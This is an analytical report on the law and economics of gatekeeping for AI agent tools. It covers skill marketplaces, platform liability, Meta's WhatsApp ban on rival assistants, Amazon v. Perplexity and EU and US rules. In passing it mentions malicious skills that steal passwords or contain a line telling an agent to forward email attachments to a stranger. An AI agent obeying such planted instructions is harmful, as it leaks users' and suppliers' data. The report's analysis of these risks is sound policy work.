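Company auditors have the same problem. Enron, an American energy company, was found in 2001 to have committed accounting fraud. According to a University of Chicago dissertation by Huang, the legal scholar Coffee concluded that gatekeeping failed there because the auditor was supposed to police a company to which it also sold services. An auditor needs a close relationship with a client to notice fraud, but the closer and more profitable the relationship, the more the auditor has to lose by reporting it.

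A paid reviewer of agent tools would also be tempted to pass tools that should fail. If it failed a popular publisher, the publisher could take its next ten tools to a more lenient certifier. Such certificates can be unreliable. Websites that carried the TRUSTe seal, for example, turned out to be less trustworthy than average.

Lawsuits may not make gatekeepers vet well. Shapira (2024) argues that American courts should rethink *in pari delicto*, a doctrine that bars people who share the blame for a wrong from suing over it. The doctrine blocks companies' negligence claims against the gatekeepers they hired. Even without it, a dishonest publisher would be unlikely to sue a lax certifier, since it wanted lax vetting.

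One remedy, proposed in *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers* (Choi 1998), is to let each certifier choose its own level of screening, commit to it for a fixed period and accept penalties if it falls short. A marketplace might promise to have a person read every update before release, and pay a penalty for each one it missed. Users could then tell it apart from a marketplace that promised nothing. Coffee later proposed harsher penalties, based on the gatekeeper's annual revenue, so that no single client would be worth the risk.

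Users could also pay for the checks, as Anthropic's Enterprise customers in effect do. The reviewer would then have less reason to please publishers, but users who couldn't pay wouldn't get the checks.

### Kraakman's four conditions for liability

If gatekeepers' own incentives are too weak, the law could strengthen them by making gatekeepers pay for harm they fail to prevent. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) sets out Kraakman's four conditions for imposing it, which the table applies to three kinds of gatekeeper.

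| Condition | Open catalogue | Skill marketplace | AI company's directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the wrongdoers can't deter serious misconduct | Met, since attackers are hard to identify | Met, for the same reason | Partly met, since the company may know who its publishers are |
| Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to act | Met | Mostly met | Partly met, since business customers want checks |
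| Gatekeepers can reliably prevent the misconduct, even if wrongdoers have other options | Not met, since the catalogue doesn't hold the code | Partly met, since attackers can publish elsewhere | Partly met, and mostly met if the company can block the tool in its own application |
| The law can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost | Not met for anything that requires reading code | Met for scanning, doubtful for human review | Mostly met, since the catalogue is smaller and the company has income |

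The official MCP Registry has the weakest incentives of the three to vet well, but it is the worst candidate for liability. It could do little to prevent the harm, so a few large claims would probably shut it down or force it to list only well-known companies. An AI company's directory could do much more to prevent harm under the same legal pressure, although it already has more reason to vet.

Skill marketplaces fall in between, and the case for holding them liable depends on what the law would require of them. Kraakman compared some gatekeepers to bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and others to chaperones, who watch and influence a client's behaviour over a long relationship. A marketplace can act as a bouncer by refusing known malware and closing an attacker's accounts, but it can't act as a chaperone because it doesn't see what a skill does after installation. The agent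 application does, so a duty to stop a skill from misusing the mailbox would make more sense for the application.

Scholars disagree about how often gatekeeper liability is worthwhile. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) points out that it must deter wrongdoing at lower cost than punishing those directly responsible, which is very hard to show. Spier and Van Loo (2025) are more favourable to liability for online platforms, arguing that economics no longer justifies a broad legal shield because platforms can profit from bad actors and can monitor them automatically. The low price of scanning a skill supports their point about monitoring, but the cost of reviewing false alarms weakens it.

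A badly designed liability rule could even discourage vetting. Zittrain describes two American defamation cases against early online services. In 1991, a court treated CompuServe as a passive distributor and cleared it. In 1995, another court held Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers because it had screened users' messages. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might want to become more passive to avoid liability. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the following year, but a rule for AI tools could easily repeat the mistake by making marketplaces that scan skills more liable than those that don't.

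### Hua and Spier's model of platform liability

Hua and Spier examine when liability would help and how much there should be. In their model, a platform connects users with safe and harmful firms. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction than safe firms do, but cause damage that exceeds the interaction's value. The platform charges firms a price and can pay for audits to detect and block harmful firms.

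If harmful firms can pay for all the damage they do, the platform doesn't need to be liable, because the prospect of paying keeps them away. Platform liability becomes useful when they can't pay or, in practice, can't be made to pay because nobody can find them, as with the publishers of many malicious skills.

Making the platform liable then leads it to raise its price to cover expected damages, which drives away harmful firms if they value access less than safe firms do. If harmful firms value access more, the platform has to rely on audits. A free skill marketplace would have to introduce a fee to screen firms by price, and the fee would also put off hobbyists.

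To maximize profit, the platform in the model audits until the cost of a little more effort reaches λ(θ*w* − *p*), where λ is the share of harmful firms, *p* is the price they pay, θ is the chance that one causes harm, and *w* is the damages the platform then owes. Without liability, *w* is zero and the expression is negative, so the platform doesn't audit at all, because it would lose a fee for every harmful firm it caught.

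As an example with invented numbers, suppose a careless publisher gains $80 from being listed on a marketplace, before paying the marketplace's $50 fee. The publisher has a 10% chance of causing $2,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $200.

- Without liability, blocking the publisher costs the marketplace $50.
- If the marketplace has to pay for all the harm, blocking saves it $200 in expected damages and loses the $50 fee, so it gains $150.
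- For everyone together, blocking is worth $120, which is the expected harm minus the publisher's $80 gain.

Full liability therefore gives the marketplace slightly too much reason to block, because the marketplace ignores part of what the publisher loses. Damages of $1,700 instead of $2,000 would make its gain exactly $120. This is why Hua and Spier find that the best level of liability may be less than the harm that firms don't pay for. Lowering damages makes sense for a useful but careless publisher, but much less sense for a password thief, whose profits few people would count as a benefit.

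The results differ when users can choose whether to deal with each firm, as shoppers do. If users can see how carefully the platform audits and would bear all the harm themselves, platform liability is unnecessary and may make things worse, because users will avoid a careless platform or pay less to use it. Liability is useful again if users can't see the platform's efforts or if others bear some of the harm.

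Skill marketplaces look more like the second case. Few users could compare two marketplaces' detectors, and much of the harm from spam or fraud falls on people who installed nothing. But the basic model assumes that audits never block a safe firm and that lawsuits cost nothing. Hua and Spier discuss both complications separately, and false alarms matter a great deal for agent tools. The model therefore supports some liability more strongly than it supports making marketplaces pay for every harm.

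### When gatekeepers remove too much

A gatekeeper that pays for harmful tools but loses little by excluding good ones will exclude too many. Suppose a skill would save its users $1,000 in total and has a 1% chance of causing $50,000 of harm. The expected harm is $500, so people are better off on balance if the skill is available. But a marketplace that earned $20 from the listing and had to pay for any harm would reject it. (These numbers are also illustrative.)

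Banks have behaved this way under laws against money laundering. Huang describes how banks drop customers who look risky, including people who already have little access to banking, and how some banks have left Caribbean countries altogether. This harms the rejected customers and their communities, and can make them poorer.

Competition can make this worse. A bank that is slightly stricter than its rivals drives some criminals to them, so the rivals become stricter too. Huang argues that they can all end up spending more on checks than they are worth. If marketplaces were liable, attackers would likewise move to the least careful one. Its competitors would want to stay more careful than it is, and would have little reason to warn it.

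Marketplaces would probably ban the most powerful tools first. Password managers and security-testing skills need access that an attacker would also want, so a cautious operator might ban them all. Users would rarely complain, because they wouldn't know which tools had been excluded.

One way to limit over-removal is to make a gatekeeper liable only for carelessness. Huang suggests moving towards such a rule, or reducing the damages, where gatekeeping harms people outside the transaction. A marketplace might have to pay if it skipped a cheap scan or left a skill up after confirming that it stole passwords, but not if a new kind of attack got past a reasonable check. The marketplace would have less reason to reject every tool that looked unusual.

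Even then, a gatekeeper that loses nothing from its mistakes may be slow to correct them, especially when it has wrongly blocked a tool that competes with one of its own.

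## When does gatekeeping shut out competitors?

A platform that runs its own agent can win users by keeping other companies' agents out. It may also have good security reasons for keeping them out, and a rule written for one purpose often serves the other.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks an outside agent to buy printer paper from a large online shop. The agent can choose the cheapest paper and ignore the products that sellers have paid the shop to feature. The agent's maker also learns what the firm buys, and next month the agent might try another shop first. If only the shop's own agent can use the site, the shop keeps the advertising income, the data and the customer.

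Fraud, privacy breaches and overloaded systems are real risks too. *Delegation Rights* lists them alongside the bypassing of advertising, which can reduce a platform's income but doesn't endanger anyone. A platform that blocks every outside agent deals with all of these at once without having to say which mattered most, and it usually holds the fraud records and traffic figures needed to find out.

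### Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

Until January 2026, people could chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp, according to the EU's competition commissioner (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). These assistants connected through the WhatsApp for Business API, which lets businesses link their own systems to WhatsApp.

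On 15 October 2025, Meta announced that it would ban other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp, which it owns, starting on 15 January 2026. The ban applied only where AI was the main service on offer, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*, so a travel agency could still message its customers. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available on WhatsApp.

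The developer of Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival complained to the European Commission, GDN Online reports. The Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation in December and sent Meta its preliminary objections in February. On 4 March Meta let the assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. In April the Commission told Meta that the fee seemed to exclude rivals just as the ban had. In May Meta offered a month of free access, according to *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* from Morningstar.

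On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), such an interim order requires both an apparent breach of competition law and a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition if the Commission waits for a final decision.

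The Commission saw an apparent breach because WhatsApp seemed to dominate consumer messaging in Europe and Meta had closed an interface built for outside businesses. It saw a risk of irreparable harm because small assistants can still challenge large ones but might not survive a long investigation. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its yearly turnover.

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach". In a statement quoted in ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), it objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for.

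The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. It rejected Meta's arguments that rival assistants didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified shutting them out, and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

On the technical side, Ribera had said in June that Meta gave "no convincing justification" for its changes, and that the order required no new engineering, only a return to what Meta had been doing until January. This is good evidence that WhatsApp could carry the assistants' traffic at the time, but weaker evidence about 2029, when the order must end at the latest, because the assistants may have many more users by then. Even so, a cap on messages from any business would deal with heavy traffic without banning businesses for the kind of service they offer, as Meta did.

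Ribera said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, so in practice it had the same effect as the ban. Neither her remarks nor the Commission's announcement gives the amount or compares it with Meta's costs. Meta's complaint about subsidising OpenAI therefore has some merit. Free access restores the earlier situation while the Commission investigates, but it doesn't establish a fair price.

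### Do rival assistants need WhatsApp?

Meta's best argument may be that people can already use ChatGPT through its own app. In *Bronner* (1998), the EU's highest court held that a dominant company rarely has to share its infrastructure, and only if competitors have no workable alternative. Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025) explains that the court later made an exception for infrastructure that a company did not develop solely for its own use. The exception came in a case about Google, which had kept an app from the energy company Enel out of Android Auto, its system for using phone apps in cars.

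The Commission seems to be relying on the exception, since it describes WhatsApp's interface as "developed for and previously open to third parties". However, Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* predicts that the final decision will depend on whether access is indispensable or merely attractive. Meta has a good chance of winning if the older test applies, but the Commission has the better case under the newer one.

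Meta's law firm, Slaughter and May, says the company appealed to the EU's General Court in August. Steptoe cites a precedent that should encourage Meta. When the Commission imposed a similar order on the data company IMS Health in 2001, the court suspended the order within months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning and thought the harm was repairable.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

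Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Amazon argued that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

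In March 2026 a district court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* The court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, barring Perplexity's Assistant from those accounts.

To win under the federal law, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without permission, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. Perplexity's appeal turned on the word "accessed", so the details of how Comet works mattered. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, gives the court's account of them:

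1. The browser, which runs on the shopper's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The Assistant follows the instructions in the shopper's browser.

Perplexity argued that its computers had never accessed Amazon's. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that it also argued that any intent to reach pages such as the checkout was the user's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and payment details. Amazon replied that the Assistant does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. Stockopedia reports that Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison at the June hearing,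 in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the injunction against Perplexity. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted by the law firm ZwillGen. Perplexity is a legal person, but the judges held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not by itself access, which means entering a computer system or part of one. So it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. The California claim failed for the same reason, even though that state's law may define access more broadly.

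MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the opinion also said an injunction "would impair consumer choice". On 10 September the court refused to rehear the case.

The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, thinks the court was right about the law and the technology, because users operate the tool. The ruling accurately describes where the requests to Amazon come from, but it is less convincing about who is in control, since Perplexity's servers work out how to navigate the site and the shopper may not be watching.

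### What the ruling leaves open

The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims, and sent the case back to the district court. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that the question was new and that the court answered it "on the facts presented".

Different facts could lead to a different answer. Some agents run the browser on their maker's computers instead of the shopper's, so those computers contact the shop directly. Perplexity's main argument wouldn't work for these agents, although a shopper might not notice the difference. The court also relied on the Assistant needing the user's direction, so it is unclear who "accesses" a site when an agent goes somewhere its user never asked it to go.

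Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service and try to block agents by technical means. The ruling stops it from using these hacking laws against Perplexity for now, but doesn't require it to let the Assistant in. The summary of Rijo's article says retailers face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar", which goes further than the court did. The court also didn't decide whether Amazon was unfairly excluding a competitor, which is a question for competition law.

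### Must large platforms resist agents?

*Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that conflicts like these follow from how large platforms make money. It defines a superplatform as the main way people reach many other companies' products or information, as Google is for web search and Amazon is for shopping. Such a platform decides what visitors see and sells the best positions. Google earned $264 billion from advertising in 2024.

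An agent that goes directly to an answer or a product skips the adverts. If enough people rely on agents, advertisers may start paying the agents' makers for better exposure, and those makers would become the new gatekeepers.

Lin and colleagues find two mild responses to outside agents inadequate. A platform can build its own agent, but Amazon's agent can only shop and Uber's can only book rides, while a traveller may want one agent that checks the flight and the hotel and then books the car. A platform can also charge for its API, but this doesn't stop agents that read the screen and click as a person would. Lin and colleagues conclude that platforms may instead disrupt agents, for instance by designing pages that confuse them. The paper presents this as a forecast and doesn't endorse it.

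Rival assistants on WhatsApp depended on its API, so Meta could shut them out by changing the API's terms. Comet uses Amazon's ordinary website instead of an API, so Amazon went to court. Amazon has since lost its injunction, which gives it more reason to try technical blocks.

But "compelled" is too strong. A shop that earns money on each sale gains when an agent brings it a buyer, and may lose that buyer if it refuses the agent. Visa and Mastercard are building systems to recognise agents so that merchants can accept them. Lin and colleagues also cite the fall in Google's share of the search market to below 90%, but that share mainly compares Google with other search engines, so it shows little about how many people now ask an agent instead.

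### A right to use certified agents

*Delegation Rights* proposes a compromise between the platform and the user. It defines a delegation right as a user's authority to let an automated agent act in the user's name and do what the user's account already permits. The user can withdraw this authority at any time. The right wouldn't cover an agent that bypasses security checks or ignores limits on the number of requests.

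The paper uses an economic model to compare three arrangements: the platform decides whether to admit agents, the user decides, or the platform must admit any agent that meets a verifiable standard. Before they bargain, the user, the agent's maker and the platform each invest in making the agent work on that platform. The model assumes that these investments are worth little elsewhere and that contracts can't cover them. The three then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution across every order in which the three could join.

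As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent would create $24 million of value on a shopping site, and adapting it to the site would cost its maker $8.5 million.

- If the platform decides, nothing happens until all three parties join. Whoever joins last adds the full $24 million, and each party is last in a third of the orders, so each gets $8 million. The agent's maker would lose money and doesn't build the agent.
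- If the user decides, suppose the user and the agent's maker could create $12 million without the platform's cooperation. The platform then adds $12 million when it joins last and nothing otherwise, so it gets $4 million. The other two get $10 million each, and the maker goes ahead.

Now suppose the agent would also cause $3 million of harm to other people unless its maker spent $1 million on security. A maker that bears less than a third of the harm won't spend the money unless it has to.

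| | Platform decides | User decides | Platform must admit certified agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's share of the value | $8m | $10m | $10m |
| Maker's costs | $8.5m | $8.5m | $9.5m |
| Does it build the agent? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to others | None | $3m | None |
| Net gain for everyone | $0 | $12.5m | $14.5m |

Certification does best here because it protects the maker's investment and makes security a condition of access. The ranking can change, though. If an unsafe agent caused more than $15.5 million of harm, letting the user decide would be worse than having no agent. *Delegation Rights* likewise finds that platform control suits services where the danger to privacy or third parties outweighs the gains from automation. Its simulations are illustrative and don't estimate the value of any real agent.

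The proposal depends on reliable certification, and TRUSTe's privacy seals show how easily certification can fail. A platform that controlled the standard could also write it so that only its own agent passed. The investment argument may be weaker for agents that can use almost any website by looking at the screen, because they need less adaptation to each site. The right also applies only to agents working inside a user's account, so it wouldn't have helped the assistants on WhatsApp, which connected as businesses.

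### Agents that are loyal to their users

Keeping platforms open to outside agents doesn't ensure that those agents serve their users. Comet's Assistant sends pictures of the user's browser to Perplexity, a company with commercial interests of its own. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) warns against "platform agents", which are controlled by today's dominant platforms or by the companies trying to replace them.

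A platform agent could learn a lot about its user and steer purchases towards sellers who pay for it. Users would also find it hard to switch, because a new agent would lack years of knowledge about them. Kapoor and colleagues expect such agents by default, since large platforms already have the users, the data and billions invested in AI.

They would prefer "agent advocates", which act only for their users and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Buyers and sellers would each have their own representative instead of sharing a go-between that profits from both. To make this possible, they propose:

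- public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own
- open standards for safety and for connecting different systems
- regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors

An agent's loyalty can be a problem when its user means harm. The agent would obediently help the salesman who emails misleading offers to strangers, and if it ran on his own computer, its developer might be unable to switch it off. Safety standards could forbid some of this, but then the agent would no longer act exclusively in its user's interests. That is probably the right compromise, because a human lawyer also owes loyalty to a client but may not help with a fraud.

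Paying for such agents may be harder. Running a capable model costs money, and an agent that is free because sellers pay commissions would soon resemble a platform agent. Subscriptions would avoid this conflict but exclude people who can't afford them, which is one reason for the public models. Users would also struggle to check whether an agent was loyal, since a paid recommendation can look like an honest one.

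### Telling protective rules from exclusionary ones

Four tests help show whether a rule protects users or mainly protects the platform's own agent.

| Test | Suggests protection | Suggests exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | The platform names a specific harm and gives evidence | The reasons are vague or keep changing |
| Equal treatment | The platform's own agent meets the same standard | Only outsiders have to meet it |
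| Less restrictive options | The platform explains why a limit wouldn't work | It bans agents where a limit would do |
| Appeal | Someone independent decides quickly | The team that runs the competing agent decides |

The Android Auto case shows why it is suspicious when a gatekeeper changes its reasons for refusing access. According to Tech Policy Press' *Interoperability in the EU*, Google first rejected Enel's app in September 2018 because Google had no template for that type of app. When Enel applied again in December, Google cited security and the resources needed to develop a template. A company may honestly discover a second problem later, but a serious security risk would probably come up the first time.

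Meta's ban plainly fails the test of equal treatment, because Meta AI stayed on WhatsApp. In other cases, a platform may reasonably ask outsiders for proof that it doesn't need for its own agent, because it can inspect and fix that agent itself. It should then admit any outsider who provides the proof.

Anthropic doesn't allow tools that move money in its tool directory without its permission, but its own app can buy business supplies. If the app's safeguards justify the difference, a developer who demonstrates equally good safeguards should get permission too.

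Less restrictive options depend on what the platform is worried about. A shop can limit the number of requests from each account if it fears overload, or ask the customer to confirm each order if it fears mistaken purchases. A fee can also be less restrictive than a ban if it reflects the cost of serving agents and an efficient competitor could afford it.

However, a shop can apply special limits only to agents it recognises, and Comet behaves like any other browser. A maker that wants its agent limited rather than banned should therefore make it identifiable. But identifiable agents are also easier to block, so platforms would need to promise makers fair treatment in return.

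A rule can fail one of these tests and still do competitors little harm. In the Android Auto case, the court accepted that it could help a platform's defence if rivals kept growing without access, but didn't treat this as decisive. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025) objects that this standard is too easy for authorities to meet, because they can always argue that a refusal might exclude someone. Regulators should therefore look at what happened to the excluded companies as well as the rule's wording.

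An appeal has to be fast to be useful. The Commission's order came nearly five months after the ban took effect, and Meta had offered free access for only one month in that time. A delay like that could ruin a start-up that relied on WhatsApp. Unless an agent already on a platform poses an urgent danger, the platform should let it stay, perhaps under tighter limits, until someone outside the competing business has heard its maker's case. If the agent is stealing passwords, for example, the platform should block it before hearing the appeal.

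## What does the law require of gatekeepers?

As of December 2026, the law mostly requires gatekeepers to deal with harmful tools once they know about them, and rarely requires them to inspect tools beforehand. It gives outside agents very few rights to enter a platform. A bill in the US Senate would create such rights, but Congress hasn't passed it.

| Law | What it means for gatekeepers | Status on 5 December 2026 |
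|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Act on reports of illegal content | In force |
| AI Act, distributors' duties (EU) | Check the paperwork of high-risk AI systems | Apply from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Compensate people harmed by defective software, in narrow cases | Covers products marketed after 8 December 2026 |
| Digital Markets Act (EU) | Open certain functions to rivals, if the platform is very large | In force |
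| Section 230 (US) | Protects platforms from many lawsuits over other people's content | In force |
| FTC Act (US) | Bans deceptive claims, including claims about safety checks | In force |
| AI AGENT Act (US) | Would make large platforms admit registered agents | In a Senate committee |

### Is a skill marketplace an online platform?

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to services offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based. It defines an online platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public (reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, 2022). ClawHub fits this definition well because publishers upload skills and ClawHub shows them to everyone.

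SkillsMP is harder to classify. Developers don't submit their skills to it, so it arguably doesn't store anything at a user's request. That could free it from a platform's duties, but it could also lose the Act's protection from liability, which covers only information stored at a user's request. The official MCP Registry does store descriptions for publishers, but its position is also uncertain because it is a free community project, and the Act covers services normally provided for payment, including payment through advertising.

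A host that qualifies for the protection isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts "expeditiously" once it finds out. Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor, so nobody could use the Act to make ClawHub scan every skill. If ClawHub scans anyway, it keeps its protection, so the EU has avoided the problem in the Prodigy case, where an online service became more liable because it screened users' messages.

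Every host must let people report illegal content through a system that is easy to use. The person reporting doesn't have to be a customer, so the supplier whose attachment leaked could report the invoice skill. A report should contain:

- an explanation of why the content is illegal
- its exact location, such as a web address
- the sender's name and email address
- a statement that the sender believes the report is accurate

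The host then counts as knowing about the content if a careful host could see that it was illegal "without a detailed legal examination". A report that quotes the line telling the agent to forward attachments to a stranger would probably be enough, but a report that the skill "seems suspicious" would not. The Act sets no deadline in hours or days.

These duties cover illegal content, which would include a skill that steals passwords. They usually wouldn't cover a skill that merely has poor security, because publishing insecure code isn't normally illegal.

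The host must also give publishers its reasons when it removes or demotes their content, if it has their contact details. This could be a lot of work for a marketplace that relies on a detector. If the marketplace with 100,000 skills in the earlier example removed everything that skill-vetter flagged, it would have to send about 7,000 explanations, most of them to honest developers.

### Small marketplaces and sellers' identities

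Online platforms have further duties, but small firms are exempt from most of them. EU rules generally define a small firm as one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in yearly turnover or assets. A larger platform must run a free complaints system for publishers and for people who report content. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so the platform can't rely on a detector alone to decide an appeal. A small skill marketplace doesn't need a complaints system, but it must still accept reports and explain removals.

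Platforms where consumers can buy from traders must also identify the traders before letting them sell. The platform must collect a trader's name, address, telephone number, payment details and proof of identity, and make "best efforts" to check them. It must also show users the trader's name and contact details. In January 2026, ClawHub required far less, only a GitHub account that was at least a week old.

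But the identity rule probably doesn't cover most skills. A hobbyist who shares a free skill usually isn't a trader, and a finance team that installs one for work isn't a consumer. The rule also exempts small firms. It suits a large marketplace that sells skills to the public much better than today's free hubs.

### Distributors under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on distributors, which are companies in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that make an AI system available. According to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of distributors* (2024), a distributor of a high-risk system must check that it has a CE mark (the maker's declaration that it meets EU rules), a declaration of conformity and instructions. *Article 24, EU AI Act* also requires distributors to cooperate with authorities trying to reduce a risk from the system.

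These duties would rarely apply to a skill marketplace. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A skill that is just a folder of instructions doesn't infer anything by itself, although a complete agent does. The duties also cover only high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants. An agent that sorts invoices would not normally count as high-risk.

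The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) because the technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and 12 months for AI in regulated products, such as machinery. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

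Another article of the AI Act deals with outside tools more directly. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools for it, covering the information and technical help the provider needs. Tools released to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, and that exemption would cover many of the skills and MCP servers discussed here.

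### When a platform is liable for a defective product

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the EU's new product liability law, treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if it would be excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons and the claim is likely to be right.

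A platform that only connects buyers with sellers is liable only if all of the following are true:

1. Consumers can buy from traders on the platform.
2. The platform presents the product in a way that would make an average consumer think it came from the platform itself or from someone under its control.
3. The injured person asks the platform to identify a responsible company in the EU, or whoever supplied the product to the platform.
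4. The platform fails to do so within a month.

A platform can therefore escape liability by knowing who its sellers are. This gives it a good reason to check identities but little reason to scan for malware.

An AI company that makes an agent application could face more liability than a marketplace. A manufacturer is responsible for a defective component if it authorised or consented to adding the component to its product. If an AI company lists a skill in its own directory and its application installs the skill with one click, an injured user could argue that the skill became a component of the application with the company's consent. The company couldn't avoid liability by showing that the defect arrived in a later update, if the update was within its control. A criminal's exploitation of the defect wouldn't reduce its liability either. Courts haven't tested this argument, since the rules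 cover only products marketed after 8 December 2026.

The directive covers a narrow range of damage. Only individuals can claim, not companies, and only for injury, damaged property, or destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. A person may have a claim if a skill deletes their family photos, but a firm has none if a skill copies its invoices to a stranger, because the data is professional and remains intact. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares a free skill on GitHub would often not be liable under it.

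### Section 230 and harmful tools in the United States

American law protects marketplaces more strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996 after the Prodigy case, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. It doesn't protect the person who wrote the information, and it doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions.

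The closest case to one over a malicious skill is *Diep v. Apple*, in which users sued Apple after an App Store app posing as a cryptocurrency wallet stole their money. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their negligence claim because they sought to hold Apple responsible for publishing someone else's app. The ruling isn't binding precedent, but a marketplace sued for listing a ClawHavoc skill would surely cite it.

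American courts have also generally protected platforms that knew about the problem. The leading case, *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), concerned false advertisements that AOL was slow to remove after a complaint. An American host that ignored a clear report would probably keep its protection, while a European host would lose it.

The best counterargument is that a skill is a product, not just something to read. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, plaintiffs already make this argument about chatbots, claiming defective design to avoid Section 230. If a marketplace does more than publish, such as by running the installation program or recommending a skill, a plaintiff can also argue that the lawsuit concerns the marketplace's own conduct.

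Courts have disagreed about how far this argument goes even for physical goods. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be liable for an exploding laptop battery sold by a third party, and that Section 230 didn't prevent this. Amazon had stored the battery, taken payment for it and shipped it. The following year, the Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon wasn't the seller of a third party's product under Texas law, because it had never owned the product.

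A free skill marketplace does much less than Amazon did in these cases. Even without Section 230, it would have other defences. American product liability law developed around physical goods and usually doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a claim over a skill that caused a physical injury would be stronger than one over a skill that leaked an invoice.

### What a "verified" label promises

Section 230 doesn't protect a marketplace's own statements. The users in *Diep* also accused Apple of misrepresenting how safe the App Store was. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't bar those claims, but it dismissed them because the users hadn't described the alleged misrepresentations in enough detail.

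The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can itself act against such statements because the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. For example, in 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it promised to make on websites carrying its privacy certification seal.

A label can also mislead even when the marketplace has checked something. Suppose it marks a publisher as "verified" after confirming only that the publisher controls a GitHub account. If ordinary users take the label to mean that somebody has examined the skill for malware, the FTC could call the label deceptive. A disclaimer on another page might not help, because the FTC has long held that fine print can't correct a misleading headline. A label that says "Controls this GitHub account" would be safer and more informative.

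A marketplace that promises checks and doesn't make them therefore faces greater legal risk than one that promises nothing. The law discourages false assurances, but it doesn't require anyone to carry out the checks that would justify them.

### How far the Digital Markets Act reaches AI services

Unlike the rules described so far, which aim to keep harmful tools out, the EU's Digital Markets Act aims to give competitors access. It applies only to companies the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and only to the services named in the designation. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it meets a high financial threshold and has a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Independent skill marketplaces are unlikely to be that big.

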